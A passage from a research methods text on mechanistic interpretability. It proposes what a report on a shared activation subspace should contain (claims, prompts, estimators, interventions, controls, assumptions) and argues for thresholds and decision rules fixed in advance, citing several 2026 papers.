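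Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to state the assumptions that connect an experiment to its conclusion. None of the ten papers they audited had a section for this, and eight at least partly treated a measure of success as if it established the cause. They also report that none of 30 papers had such a section, but that audit is weak evidence about the full texts because its coders saw only abstracts and publication details.

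A report on a shared subspace should contain:

1. **The claim.** Give an explanation for each part of the subspace, with its layer, token positions and tasks, and state whether the claim is causal.

2. **The prompts.** Show which templates occur with which tasks and answers, and give results for each pair of templates. When Yuan and Su patched whole activations from English into another form, 65 to 73 percent of the top tokens survived in mathematical notation but only 16 to 22 percent in Python. An average would hide this difference.

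3. **The subspace.** Describe the estimator, the centering and the rule for choosing the rank. Give the reconstruction share with and without the dominant component.

4. **The interventions.** Give the formula and the replacement value, and say where any mean comes from. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* took its means from one text collection, separately for starting and later tokens, and applied them to others.

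5. **The controls.** Put them next to the main result. Hindupur and colleagues, for example, plot a direction fitted to the case under test beside one fitted to another case and a patch of the whole activation.

6. **The assumptions.** Test at least one, such as the absence of dormant pathways, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

### What to fix beforehand

The researcher should choose the thresholds before seeing the results. The numbers here are only examples:

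| Quantity | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| Effect of the interchange, relative to whole-state patching | 80 to 110 percent on the worst held-out task and template |
| Answers changed by controls of equal rank and equal energy | At most 5 percent |
| Rise in next-token loss on unrelated text, for a compact variable | At most 0.05 |
| Specificity score, for a task-specific part | At least 30 points |
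| Gain from doubling the rank, for a compact variable | At most 5 points |

Thresholds should be relative to controls wherever possible, because even ten random dimensions would have passed a 90 percent threshold in Yuan and Su's patching test.

Combining the tests also requires specifying which one settles the question. Shao and colleagues would reject their claim about prompt-estimated directions if removing those directions had effects comparable to removing directions estimated from generated tokens. By that criterion, their results on seven multiple-choice tasks support the claim, but the average result on eight forced-choice tasks in the appendix contradicts it.

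*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, archiving the thresholds, test sets, random seeds and the wording of the claim for every possible outcome before each experiment. All three of its first-stage tests failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that its fixed thresholds exposed a problem with a common shortcut for estimating patching effects, whose estimates correlated negatively with the measured effects late in training.

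Finally, the decision rule should allow for uncertainty. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) decides each prediction by where its confidence interval lies relative to a threshold fixed in advance, and under this rule it reported the reverse of what it had predicted. With a minimum of 80 percent, an interval from 84 to 91 would pass and one from 60 to 72 would fail. An interval from 74 to 86 would be inconclusive, and the researcher would need a new experiment with more prompts to settle the question.
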